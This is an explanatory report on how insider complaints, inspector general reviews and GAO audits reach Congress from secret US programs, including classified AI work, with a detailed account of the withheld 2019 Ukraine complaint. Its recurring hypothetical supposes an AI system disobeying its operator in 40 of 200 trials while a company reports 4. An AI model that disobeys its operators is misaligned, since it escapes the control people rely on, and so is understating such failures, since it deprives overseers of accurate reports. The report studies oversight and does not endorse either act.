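# Whistleblower and auditor channels into secret US government programs

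## Secret programs and the three routes by which outsiders learn of problems

The United States government runs some programs in secret, including spy satellites, covert operations abroad, certain weapons and some work on artificial intelligence. The public, most federal officials and most members of Congress cannot inspect them. The law provides three main routes by which outsiders can learn of problems in these programs: a complaint by an insider, an inquiry by an inspector general (an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it), and an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own audit agency. Outsiders would have to rely on the same routes to learn of a problem in a classified AI program, meaning government development, testing or use of advanced AI whose existence or details are secret, including contract work by private companies.

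### Classification and need to know

Officials classify information when they decide that its release would damage national security, and they restrict who may see it. The rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) and were still in force in 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, by ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification. The three levels are Confidential, for information whose disclosure officials expect to cause damage, Secret, for serious damage, and Top Secret, for "exceptionally grave damage". Officials can classify information about technological matters that bear on national security and about the capabilities or weaknesses of systems, so a test report on a military AI model would easily qualify. A company's report also qualifies if the company wrote it for the government.

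A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see secrets up to a given level. To gain access, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which the order defines as a determination, made within the executive branch, that the person requires specific information for a lawful government function. An analyst who studies foreign shipping may hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to read about a new satellite.

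The executive branch decides who needs to know. But in 1998 lawmakers declared that Congress has a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch, including the intelligence agencies, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress's research staff. The two positions have been in tension ever since.

A special access program is a classified program whose details are restricted to a named list of people, in addition to the normal clearance rules. A few have even tighter limits, including on disclosure to Congress. Being "read in" means getting formal access to such a program, usually with a briefing on what it is and how to protect it. Someone who is not read in may not know that the program exists.

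In *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*, Hinton (2001), a GAO director, told Congress that the CIA had turned down some requests from GAO auditors, even though many of them held the clearances needed to review intelligence material. He testified that the CIA refused requests it thought were a form of oversight, regardless of how highly classified the material was.

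### The agencies and their overseers in Congress

The intelligence community consists of the 18 US agencies and offices that the law lists as doing intelligence work. They include the CIA, the FBI's intelligence branch, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates them. Congress created the post after the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks published its report, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026).

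The DNI coordinates the intelligence agencies, which gives the office less power than commanding them would. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing joint assessments with the DNI's analysts, and it has only recently resumed on some of them, according to Banco and Landay (2026), *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*. The present DNI, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Since the DNI is one of the people to whom intelligence staff may lawfully report wrongdoing, a complaint about an AI system could now go to the official who leads AI policy.

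Two committees of Congress oversee the intelligence community, one in the Senate (founded in 1976) and one in the House (1977). The president must by law keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But they get most of their information from the agencies they oversee, and those agencies can stop providing it. Banco and Landay's sources described two interruptions, one after the US military intervention in Iran in June 2025 and one after the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Each time, lawmakers and their staffs briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of the then DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, whose team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

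On the most sensitive matters, only the Gang of Eight in Congress is told: the party leaders of both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee. A 1980 law lets the president limit advance notice of certain covert actions to this group in extraordinary circumstances, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that members notified this way could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to colleagues on their own committee. No statute seems to impose that silence. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* cites research for Congress that traced it mostly to convention.

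### The three routes

In the first route, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency who wants to tell Congress about a grave problem (an "urgent concern", in the statute's term) can take it to an inspector general. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who must forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. The complaint passes through two executive branch officials before it reaches Congress.

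The second route starts with an inspector general, who may act on a complaint or without one. Most large agencies have their own inspector general, and the intelligence community inspector general (ICIG), who sits in the DNI's office, covers all 18 intelligence agencies. The results go to the head of the agency and to Congress, though Congress may have to ask for them. The DNI must give the committees any ICIG report that one of their top members requests, as DeVine notes. Inspectors general are executive-branch officials with a duty to both their agency and Congress. The CIA's inspector general, for example, must win Senate confirmation and reports directly to the CIA's director.

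The third route, a GAO audit, runs through Congress. GAO can begin an audit when its head, the Comptroller General, decides to, when either chamber orders one, or when a committee with jurisdiction asks. In 2001 Hinton said that GAO spent almost 90 percent of its staff time directly on congressional requests. GAO reports its findings to Congress and does not need an agency head to agree to forward them. However, a person inside a secret program cannot order an audit, and the auditors can report only on what the agency lets them see.

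### Five steps from a problem to a remedy

To surface a problem, in the sense that matters here, is to bring it from the person who first sees it to a person who can do something about it. That takes five steps:

1. Someone notices the problem.
2. Someone reports it.
3. Whoever receives the report passes it on.
4. The recipient can check it.
5. Someone can act on it.

All five steps must succeed. If each worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 59 percent of the time. The steps are not really independent, because people who expect a report to be ignored have less reason to write it. Later sections follow each route through these steps and show where it fails.

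In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for a company that tests an AI system for an intelligence agency. Her logs show that the system disobeyed its operator in 40 of 200 trials, but her company's report to the agency lists 4.

She notices only because she happened to see both documents. The company could properly have let her run the trials but kept the report among its managers, on the grounds that she didn't need to know its contents. Then nobody who read the false number would have seen the true one. Even when secrecy rules are used for their proper purpose, they reduce the number of people who could catch a falsehood.

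Next she has to report it to the right person. The U.S. Code section *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* lets a contractor's employee report to her own supervisors or the head of her company, to the responsible officials at the agency, to the agency's inspector general or the ICIG, to the DNI, or to the intelligence committees and their members. She needs only a reasonable belief, not proof, that someone broke a federal rule or that there is a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Her report counts even if the supervisor who hears it took part in the falsification, which she may have no way of knowing. Her case would be weaker if her objection were that the agency should not use AI for this work at all, because ODNI's *What Is Whistleblowing?* excludes policy disputes from whistleblowing.

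That page mentions in passing that whistleblowing can include giving information to Congress through proper channels, but its list of authorized recipients omits the intelligence committees, which the statute names. An engineer who relied on the list alone would wrongly think that every lawful recipient worked for the executive branch.

If a whistleblower goes to the agency's inspector general, the inspector general has to find her credible. The head of the agency, who may already have assured Congress that the system works, then has to forward her complaint. Telling only her supervisor would not start the formal procedure for reaching Congress.

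If the complaint reaches the committee, its members must weigh an engineer's word against a company's signed report. To check the engineer's claim, a staff member must be read in to the program, obtain the logs, and understand AI testing well enough to tell whether the system disobeyed or the trial was badly designed.

The engineer's report could get through the first four steps without anyone stopping the system. The head of the agency can stop using the system immediately. An inspector general can recommend that, and a committee can question the head of the agency behind closed doors or try to restrict the program's budget, which takes longer. ODNI describes authorized recipients as people who can correct the wrongdoing reported to them. The head of the agency can do so directly, but the inspectors general and committee members on the statute's list have to persuade or compel someone else.

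### Lawful disclosure and leaking

If she sends the logs to a newspaper instead, her legal position is very different, even though the facts and her motive are the same.

A lawful disclosure goes to a recipient authorized by law, while a leak bypasses those recipients and goes to the press or the public. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) points out that US law does not define "leak". The paper uses the word in its everyday sense, for an insider or former insider deliberately giving protected government information to the media or the public. A friend who has a Top Secret clearance but is not read in to the program is also an unauthorized recipient. Even an insider's own representative in Congress may be a risky choice, since the statute's list of protected recipients names the intelligence committees and their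 members, not Congress at large.

No single law makes every leak a crime. Prosecutors rely mostly on the Espionage Act, which dates from the First World War. One of its sections provides for up to ten years in prison for giving national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, and according to the Congressional Research Service almost every case about a leak to the press involves that section. The information does not have to carry a classification stamp, and courts tend to defer to the executive branch on what counts as national defense information. Good intentions have been a poor defense. Some prosecutions of self-described whistleblowers have failed, but Mulligan and Elsea found no one whom a court acquitted because the public interest justified the leak. (The newspapers themselves have fared better: the government has never prosecuted a traditional news organization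 for publishing leaked material.)

The main reason for the difference is that an inspector general can investigate the falsified test without revealing the system's weaknesses to foreign governments. Those governments can read a newspaper story, and nobody can take it back once it is published. A leaker also substitutes her own judgment of what is safe to publish for that of officials who may know of dangers she does not.

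That reasoning depends on the lawful routes working. If they fail, the public may never learn of a problem that officials had no right to hide. The Obama administration's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But its remedy is internal. Someone with authorized access can challenge the classification within the agency and then appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. If she loses, the order does not allow her to publish the information.

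Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked National Security Agency documents to the press in 2013, argued that the official channels gave no protection to someone in his position. He had a point about reprisals. Contractors could use the complaint procedure, but Congress did not give them specific protection against retaliation for doing so until January 2018, as DeVine recounts. That protection covered reports through authorized channels but not disclosures to the press.

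## How an urgent complaint travels from an intelligence employee to Congress

The complaint route dates from the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. As DeVine points out, the original act, despite its title, set out a procedure for complaints but gave no specific protection against reprisal, which came later. Congress wrote the act to get around a dispute with the White House over whether officials need permission before telling a member of Congress a secret.

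### The quarrel behind the 1998 act

In 1995 Richard Nuccio, a State Department official who worked on Guatemala, told Representative Robert Torricelli that a Guatemalan colonel paid by the CIA had links to the killings of an American innkeeper and a guerrilla leader married to an American lawyer. Torricelli, who sat on the House intelligence committee, made the story public. The CIA's director appointed a panel to review what Nuccio had done and later took away his access to the agency's secrets.

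The panel asked for advice from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch in practice. In November 1996 the office replied that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to hand national security information to its members without official permission. It reasoned that the president, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch, needs "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over such information, including over its disclosure to Congress.

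The opinion upset an informal truce, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), the report that accompanied the bill. Managers had sometimes discouraged staff from approaching the committees but, as far as the House committee knew, had not punished anyone who did. The Senate responded with a provision that would have required the president to tell all executive branch employees that they could lawfully take classified evidence of wrongdoing to an oversight committee. The White House threatened a veto. The Senate passed a modified version by 93 votes to 1 in March 1998, and the White House threatened a veto again.

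The House committee also rejected the opinion. It relied partly on Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Congressional Research Service, who testified that the Constitution divides responsibility for national security between Congress and the executive branch. On that view, the president's duty to carry out the laws extends to laws that limit his control over his staff. The committee declared Congress's need to know and found "no basis in law" for requiring employees to get prior authorization. It had observed as early as 1980 that the courts had never settled the matter.

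The executive branch had practical objections too, and the committee called them compelling. The CIA's general counsel wanted to be able to stop a whistleblower from describing a covert action to committee members outside the small group whom the president had notified. He also worried about tipping off an employee under investigation for espionage. The first draft of the bill met these worries with a "holdback" clause, which acknowledged that an agency head could block a disclosure in exceptional circumstances. Porter Goss, the committee's chairman, then took the clause out. He expected agency heads to raise such problems with the committee in private. (A Justice Department witness had testified that the bill was constitutional, but that was while it still contained the clause.)

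Under the resulting compromise, complaints go to Congress through the agency head. Congress had made a similar bargain in 1978, when it created inspectors general across the government. The House had wanted their reports of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to go to Congress without an agency head's approval. The Justice Department objected, and the Senate had the agency heads pass the reports on instead. In its report that year, the Senate accepted that an agency head might, in rare cases, delete material that the law forbids anyone to disclose, and it left claims of presidential privilege unresolved. The House committee quoted that passage at length in 1998 as the basis of its own bill. An agency head who wants to withhold part of a complaint can therefore cite some history, although the procedure itself does not grant that power.

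Goss also asked junior and mid-level intelligence officers what would encourage them to report serious problems, and they said they wanted a protected path through the inspector general in their own building. The committee heard that they were reluctant to "break ranks" by going outside their agencies, and psychologists who worked for the agencies agreed. The act made this path an additional way to reach Congress. For employees who still went straight to the committees, the House committee said only that it hoped the old truce would return.

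### Who can complain, and about what

The procedure now appears in three statutes, which differ mainly in which inspector general receives the complaint. CIA staff can complain to the CIA's inspector general under 50 U.S.C. 3517. Under 5 U.S.C. 416, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, FBI staff can complain to the Justice Department's inspector general, and staff of the four big Defense Department intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, can complain to the Pentagon's. Those four agencies' own inspectors general can also accept a complaint but must forward it to the Pentagon's inspector general within seven days. Anyone in the intelligence community can instead complain to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community under 50 U.S.C. 3033(k)(5). All three statutes cover contractors' employees, and since December 2024 they have also covered former employees who complain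 about something that happened while they were employed.

The U.S. Code section *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* recognizes three kinds of urgent concern:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, deficiency or breach of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, provided that it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy
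- a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or a willful withholding of such a fact
- a reprisal, or a threat of one, against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

The engineer in the hypothetical case, whose logs show 40 acts of disobedience when her company reported only 4, would probably rely on the first kind. If the agency had repeated the company's figure to Congress, she could add the second kind. The word "willful" applies only to withholding, so on a natural reading the agency's statement would count even if the agency believed it.

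Congress has changed this definition since it created the ICIG in October 2010. The ICIG replaced an inspector general whose authority was limited to the DNI's office, and it received a version of the complaint procedure. In that version, a problem of the first kind had to involve classified information and fall within the DNI's "responsibility and authority".

The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) relied on the second condition to conclude that the DNI did not have to forward a complaint about a presidential phone call. Congress responded with two laws. The intelligence law for fiscal 2022, enacted in March 2022, gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. The law for fiscal 2023, enacted in December 2022, dropped both conditions.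 A complaint to the ICIG can now concern unclassified matters and activities outside the DNI's authority, as long as they are intelligence activities of the federal government.

An urgent concern must still involve a problem in an "intelligence activity," so a complaint does not qualify just because it comes from an intelligence agency's employee. The paragraph that defines an urgent concern does not define "intelligence activity." In one recent case, the ICIG turned down a complaint that an intelligence agency's equal-opportunity office had mishandled an employee's grievance and leaked protected information about it. The ICIG treated this as an individual employment matter, not a problem in the running of an intelligence activity.

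A National Security Agency employee who looks up the law may well find the old definition. The printed text of 5 U.S.C. 416, whose heading is *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, still requires classified information and omits the inspectors general's sole authority. An editorial note to the section explains why. In December 2022 Congress reissued the inspector general laws in a new arrangement, using the text as of October 2021. The two 2022 amendments therefore appear only in the note, although DeVine treats the newer definition as common to all three statutes.

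### The deadlines, with dates

Suppose the engineer writes to the ICIG on Monday, March 1, 2027. She must complain in writing, but if she cannot, the office must write down what she tells it. Even if she had no right to read her company's report, since December 2024 her disclosure to the inspector general does not breach her nondisclosure agreement, as long as she follows the security rules. For example, she could not take the report home first.

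On Thursday, March 4, the office asks the engineer whether she intends to tell Congress, and she confirms that she does. Her confirmation starts the 14 calendar days in which the ICIG must decide whether the complaint appears credible. Counting March 4 as the first day, the deadline is Wednesday, March 17. The ICIG finds the complaint credible that day and sends it to the DNI in the afternoon. The DNI then has seven calendar days, until March 24, to forward it to the two intelligence committees with any comments. The ICIG must notify the engineer of each step within three days, so she should know by March 27 that the committees have her complaint.

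The whole process takes 23 days from the employee's first letter. It would have taken 20 if she had stated in that letter that she intended to report the matter to Congress. Before December 2024, the inspector general's 14 days to make a decision ran from the day the complaint was received. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still describes the old rule. An employee who relies on it might wait two weeks for a decision when the 14-day period has not started.

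If an employee reports an urgent concern without intending to tell Congress, the ICIG can investigate it but has no deadline and no duty to begin the process that sends it to the congressional committees. One person who filed an urgent concern in late 2025 or early 2026 later withdrew the intention to report to Congress. The ICIG then ended the procedure but kept reviewing the allegations.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in 1998 that it intended to give inspectors general "only a limited ability" to judge a complaint's credibility, based on the allegations as the employee made them. The committee proposed 60 days for that judgment, but the law as enacted allows 14. In that time, an inspector general can interview a few people and request some records, but can hardly rerun a set of AI trials.

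Read literally, the statute may require the ICIG to send every complaint to the DNI. The ICIG must decide "whether" a complaint appears credible and, upon making "such a determination", send the DNI a notice of it with the complaint. A finding that a complaint is not credible is also a determination. In practice, the ICIG sends only complaints that appear both urgent and credible, and DeVine describes the duty the same way.

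The DNI can comment on a complaint, but the paragraph does not authorize the DNI to edit or hold it, and it sets no penalty for missing the seven-day deadline. Under 5 U.S.C. 416, an agency head who sees a conflict of interest, for example because the complaint is about them, must return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the DNI instead and, for Defense Department agencies, to the Secretary of Defense as well. The agency head alone decides whether there is a conflict. The ICIG's statute has no equivalent rule, so a complaint to the ICIG about the DNI still has to go through the DNI.

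The engineer has one way to alert Congress from the start. Since 2014, anyone who has complained to the ICIG has been able to tell a member or staffer of either committee that the complaint exists and when it was made. She could do that on March 1. She could not say what the complaint was about, but the committee would know to ask for it if it had not arrived by the end of the month.

### Going to the committees directly

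If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not send it accurately to the agency head, the employee may contact either or both committees herself. She must first give the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she intends to contact the committees. She must then obtain "direction" from the agency head, again through the inspector general, on how to do so securely, and follow it.

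This security direction is sensible because an engineer who emailed her logs to a congressional office would expose them to anyone who could break into an ordinary mail server. The committees have secure rooms and cleared staff, but she may not know how to reach them. The direction covers how she contacts the committees, and nothing in the statute lets the agency head decide whether she may do so. The House committee also expected that she could give notice and receive the direction anonymously through the inspector general.

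But the statute sets no deadline for the DNI's direction. Suppose that on March 17 the ICIG had found the engineer's complaint not credible, and that she gave notice on March 22. The DNI could reply the next day or in September without being late under the U.S. Code as it stood in November 2026. The Senate intelligence committee has proposed a seven-day limit in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Until the direction comes, she cannot lawfully use this path, so an official, possibly the one whose program she is complaining about, can delay her indefinitely by doing nothing.

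An employee whose complaint is delayed can't easily challenge the delay in court. Under all three statutes, the actions of agency heads and inspectors general in this procedure are "not subject to judicial review". A lawyer might argue that the phrase covers actions but not a failure to act, but the employee would have to win that argument before a judge considered whether the delay was reasonable.

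The employee also has no clear right to go to the committees herself if the inspector general finds her complaint credible and sends it accurately to the agency head, but the agency head does not forward it. The inspector general has then done everything the statute requires, so neither trigger has occurred. The House committee seems to have intended a broader path. Its 1998 report describes the path as open whenever a complaint has not gone to Congress, or has not gone accurately, and it makes the employee the only judge of accuracy. But the text of the bill and of the current law refers only to what the inspector general does.

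Complaints that the inspector general considers not urgent may fall into a similar gap. The flow chart in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) starts with whether a complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern. If it does not, the process is "complete". The chart leads to the direct path only when a complaint meets the definition but is not found credible. An employee could argue that a complaint stopped at the first step has not reached the DNI in accurate form, or in any form, so the statute lets her take the direct path. She would still need the DNI to give security direction and the ICIG to pass it on.

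Since 2022, inspectors general have had sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent. Nobody else in the executive branch, including the agency head and the Justice Department, can overrule that decision, even when the inspector general finds that a complaint is not urgent. The courts cannot review it either. Congress could still disagree with a finding that a complaint is not urgent, but only if it knew enough about the complaint to ask.

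### How many complaints there are, and what became of them

People contacted the ICIG's hotline 1,177 times between October 2025 and March 2026. The office classed 318 of these as complaints, meaning specific allegations within its remit. Most of the rest were inquiries and referrals. Seven submissions were urgent concerns. The 2026 report also gives figures for earlier half-years.

| Half-year | All contacts | Complaints |
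|---|---|---|
| October 2022 – March 2023 | 867 | 116 |
| April – September 2023 | 1,098 | 165 |
| October 2023 – March 2024 | 1,352 | 149 |
| April – September 2024 | 1,080 | 144 |
| October 2024 – March 2025 | 892 | 169 |
| April – September 2025 | 1,145 | 247 |
| October 2025 – March 2026 | 1,177 | 318 |

In the latest figures, contacts rose 3 percent from the previous half-year, while complaints rose 29 percent and were nearly double those of a year before. The office described this as a slight increase, which fits the contacts but not the complaints. Contacts grew from 663 in fiscal 2019 to 2,432 in fiscal 2024, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). Urgent concerns remain rare. The office opened three between October 2024 and March 2025, and seven in the same period a year later.

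By the end of March 2026, none of those seven complaints had gone to the DNI or Congress. The ICIG judged three to be neither urgent nor credible, and judged that two others came from people who were not eligible to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

One of the two complainants without standing alleged that a defense contractor had used Top Secret information to make products that it sold to foreign militaries as open-source intelligence. The complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community, so the ICIG referred the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. The allegation was serious, but the procedure depends on who employs the complainant as well as on what the complaint alleges.

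The three rejections raise a question about how the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) applies the definition of an urgent concern. In one, a former intelligence employee had allegedly told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans in breach of the rules. The ICIG concluded that this was not an urgent concern because no collection had taken place, witnesses contradicted the complainant's account, and no records supported it. The ICIG rejected another complaint, which alleged abuse of authority, because the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the officials' motives and offered no documents or witnesses. These reasons mostly concern whether the allegations were true, rather than whether the alleged conduct would be serious enough to qualify.

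The chart shows a route to the committees if the ICIG treats weak evidence as a failure of credibility, but no route if it treats weak evidence as a failure of urgency. In the abuse-of-authority case, the office received more evidence after the 14 days had run out and has left open the possibility of further work under its general powers. Those powers do not require it to send the complaint to Congress.

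None of this proves that the rejections were wrong, and some of the complaints may well have been baseless. The office that made the decisions also wrote the public summaries, which are only a few sentences each. Outsiders cannot tell which rejections were sound without the underlying evidence, which is classified or confidential.

The counts are even less useful for judging how many serious problems exist. The office puts the intelligence workforce at about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel. Seven urgent concerns in six months from a workforce that size might mean that serious problems are rare, or that most people who see one keep quiet, as the officers Goss consulted suggested they would. A rise in complaints could likewise come from more wrongdoing, more trust in the hotline or better publicity for it.

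The hotline also receives few complaints from the largest agencies. Of the 318 complaints, 111 came from the DNI's office and 101 from members of the public, while 17 came from the National Security Agency and 14 from the CIA. Staff at those agencies can go to other inspectors general, and the ICIG's figures exclude those cases. In 2019, Congress ordered the ICIG to set up a system that would notify the office of whistleblower complaints across the intelligence community. The office reported in 2026 that only a few inspectors general take part, that staff compile the reports by hand, and that the notices arrive too late to meet the law's requirements.

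## The 2019 complaint that the executive branch withheld from Congress

The best-documented test of the complaint procedure began on August 12, 2019. An intelligence employee who had worked on assignment at the White House complained to Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, about a phone call between President Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it to Congress within the seven days the statute allows.

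### From August 12 to September 26

About a dozen officials monitored Trump's July 25 call with Zelensky from the White House Situation Room, and White House officials later told the complainant about it. According to the Justice Department, the complaint alleged that Trump had asked Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a potential rival in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter. It also alleged that Trump wanted Ukraine to look into whether the foreign interference in the 2016 US election had started there, and wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet his personal lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, and Attorney General William Barr. The complainant added that Trump had suspended all US security aid to Ukraine, and that officials had moved the record of the call to a computer system reserved for especially sensitive intelligence programs.

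Atkinson used all 14 days of his review. On August 26 he sent the complaint to Maguire, who had been acting DNI for less than two weeks and now had until September 2 to forward it.

Maguire had two doubts about forwarding the complaint. Calls between the president and foreign leaders are usually subject to executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications from Congress. He also did not think the complaint fit the legal definition of an urgent concern. His staff took the first question to the White House counsel and the second to the Office of Legal Counsel. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Whistleblower Disclosure* (2019), the transcript of his later testimony, Maguire gives conflicting accounts of which office they consulted first before settling on the White House. The Office of Legal Counsel advised on September 3, a day after the deadline, that he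 did not have to forward the complaint.

On September 9 the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) notified the committees that he had received a complaint he found credible and urgent, and that Maguire had not passed it on. Atkinson did not describe the complaint's subject. He noted that in the past the DNI had let complaints go to the committees even when the ICIG found they were not urgent.

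Adam Schiff (2019), the Democratic chairman of the House committee, wrote to Maguire the next day and accused him of illegally withholding the complaint. On September 13, the DNI's general counsel, Jason Klitenic, explained the refusal in a letter. The committee issued a subpoena that evening. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019) acknowledged the subpoena in its reply on September 17 but still did not hand over the complaint.

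On the same day, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) told the committees that he and Maguire had reached an impasse. Maguire had not allowed him to disclose even the general subject of the complaint, and apparently did not intend to give the complainant the security direction needed to contact the committees directly.

The press reported what the complaint was about before Congress found out. Coogle (2020), in *Interfering with the Watchman*, a law review essay on the affair, cites two Washington Post reports. The first, on September 18, connected the complaint to Trump's communications with a foreign leader, and the second, a day later, connected it to Ukraine. On September 19 Atkinson briefed the House committee behind closed doors, and Schiff said that day that the committee was still trying to determine what the urgent concern was. In remarks that the House Intelligence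 Committee (2019) published, he called the system "badly broken" if the subject of a complaint could keep it from Congress, but he thought the law itself was fine.

On September 24 the complainant's lawyer gave formal notice that his client would contact the House committee directly and asked Maguire for security direction, according to a reply from Schiff (2019). House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry the same day. The White House published its record of the call on September 25. Late that day the committees received the complaint, 44 days after the employee filed it and 23 days after the deadline. The House committee published it the next morning, before Maguire testified. In December the House impeached Trump, and the Senate later acquitted him.

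### The Office of Legal Counsel's argument

Steven Engel, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel, signed the opinion. He did not dispute that the complaint was credible, and he took no position on whether Trump had broken the law. He asked only whether the statute obliged Maguire to forward the complaint, and he argued as follows:

1. The DNI must forward a complaint only if it presents an urgent concern. Each step of the procedure builds on the one before, so if the complaint does not qualify at the start, no later duty arises.
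2. An urgent concern of the kind that Atkinson had found must relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity within the DNI's responsibility and authority.
3. An intelligence activity is something that the intelligence agencies do under the DNI's supervision, such as gathering intelligence or countering foreign spies.
4. The president is not a member of the intelligence community, and his call was diplomacy, with no aim of collecting or analyzing intelligence.
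5. The complaint therefore did not present an urgent concern, and Maguire had no duty to forward it.

The third step is the most open to challenge because the statute does not define "intelligence activity." Engel inferred a meaning from other parts of the same body of law, which use the phrase for the work and budgets of the intelligence agencies, and from a 1981 executive order that defines it similarly.

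Atkinson had read the DNI's responsibilities more broadly. The intelligence agencies, under the DNI's direction, protect US elections from foreign interference, and Trump had ordered the DNI to report any interference within 45 days after a federal election. On that view, a president who sought foreign help with his campaign was causing a problem that the DNI had a duty to address. Engel replied that an inspector general's job is to "watch the watchers," not to investigate the threats they watch for. He cited a court ruling that the Transportation Department's inspector general had exceeded his authority by joining one of the department's routine investigations.

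Coogle objects to this comparison because Atkinson had only checked whether an employee's complaint was believable, as the statute required, and had not opened an investigation into election interference.

In its opinion, the Justice Department accepted that an outsider's conduct can sometimes qualify, for example when someone defrauds an intelligence agency. The engineer in the hypothetical case would have had a much stronger claim in 2019 than this complainant, because her company gave its false test report to an intelligence agency.

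Engel also wrote that an inspector general who learns of a possible crime outside the intelligence community should refer it to the Justice Department. The department's Criminal Division received this complaint, but the complaint mentioned Barr, who ran the department, and a criminal referral does not inform Congress.

The opinion left two of the complainant's allegations largely unexamined. Atkinson had suggested in a footnote that the suspension of aid might involve the DNI's budget duties, but he did not explain how. He had not relied on the claim that officials moved the record of the call to the restricted computer system.

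### Whether "shall" left the DNI a choice

Under the statute, the DNI "shall" forward what the ICIG sends. In a letter to Barr from the House Intelligence Committee (2019), Schiff argued that this word did not allow the DNI, the Justice Department or the White House to second-guess the ICIG. He understood this to be the first complaint, credible or not, that the DNI's office had withheld from the committees since Congress created the ICIG in 2010. He added that the statute does not require the accused to belong to the intelligence community.

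The two sides disagreed about who decides whether a complaint is an urgent concern, which the statute did not specify in 2019. Engel could agree that "shall" is mandatory without settling that question. A court that "shall" hear every appeal within 30 days, for example, still has to decide whether a given document is an appeal.

The council that represents federal inspectors general sided with Atkinson in an October 22 letter. It argued that Congress had entrusted the decision to the ICIG and that Engel's office had substituted its own judgment. It also proposed a ground Atkinson had not used, the possible misuse of an intelligence computer system to hide the record of the call.

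Coogle argues that Congress sent complaints to independent inspectors general because agency heads may want to stop them, so reading the law to let the DNI overrule the ICIG brings back the problem Congress was trying to solve. She uses Schiff's word, "conduit," to describe the DNI's role. She also notes that the statute lets the DNI halt an ICIG investigation to protect vital national security interests, but that neither the opinion nor Engel's later defense of it relied on that power. Her argument is about who had authority to decide whether the complaint was an urgent concern, and she takes no position on whether it was one.

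Reecer (2020), in *The Ethical Dilemmas of the Office of Legal Counsel*, treats the office's authority to review the ICIG's finding as an open question. She points out that the statute set no procedure for a DNI who disagrees with that finding.

The statute may offer a partial answer because it lets the DNI attach comments. Maguire could have forwarded the complaint on time with a note saying he did not consider it an urgent concern, and Congress would have had both the allegation and his objection. Coogle credits a version of this argument to Robert Litt, a former general counsel of the DNI's office.

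Engel replied to the inspectors general on October 25, in a letter from the Office of Legal Counsel (2019). He wrote that the statute requires the ICIG to determine only whether a complaint appears credible. It gives neither the ICIG nor the DNI final authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent, so each official must check that the law applies before acting under it. He added that how much to encourage whistleblowers was a question for Congress. He knew of no rule against using the restricted computer system in this way, and Maguire had testified that the White House's handling of transcripts was outside his authority.

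Atkinson had also worried that employees who used the procedure in good faith might lose their protection from reprisal if someone later decided that their concern was not urgent. Engel answered that other laws protected them either way.

Engel had a fair point about what the 2019 text left out, but his reading had severe practical effects. No court could review the DNI's decision, and Congress could hardly object to the withholding of a complaint it did not know about. The same reading blocked the employee's direct path to the committees. Klitenic wrote in his September 13 letter for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019) that this path, too, was only for urgent concerns.

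### Executive privilege

Maguire might have withheld the complaint even if he had agreed that it was urgent. He testified that the opinion left him free to forward the complaint voluntarily, but that he could not do so because of executive privilege. White House lawyers had advised that much of it was subject to that privilege, which he had no authority to waive.

The president, whom the complaint accused, never formally asserted the privilege. Maguire explained that the White House was still deciding whether to. A DNI can evidently hold a complaint for weeks because the president might claim privilege, and the president does not have to claim or defend it in the meantime.

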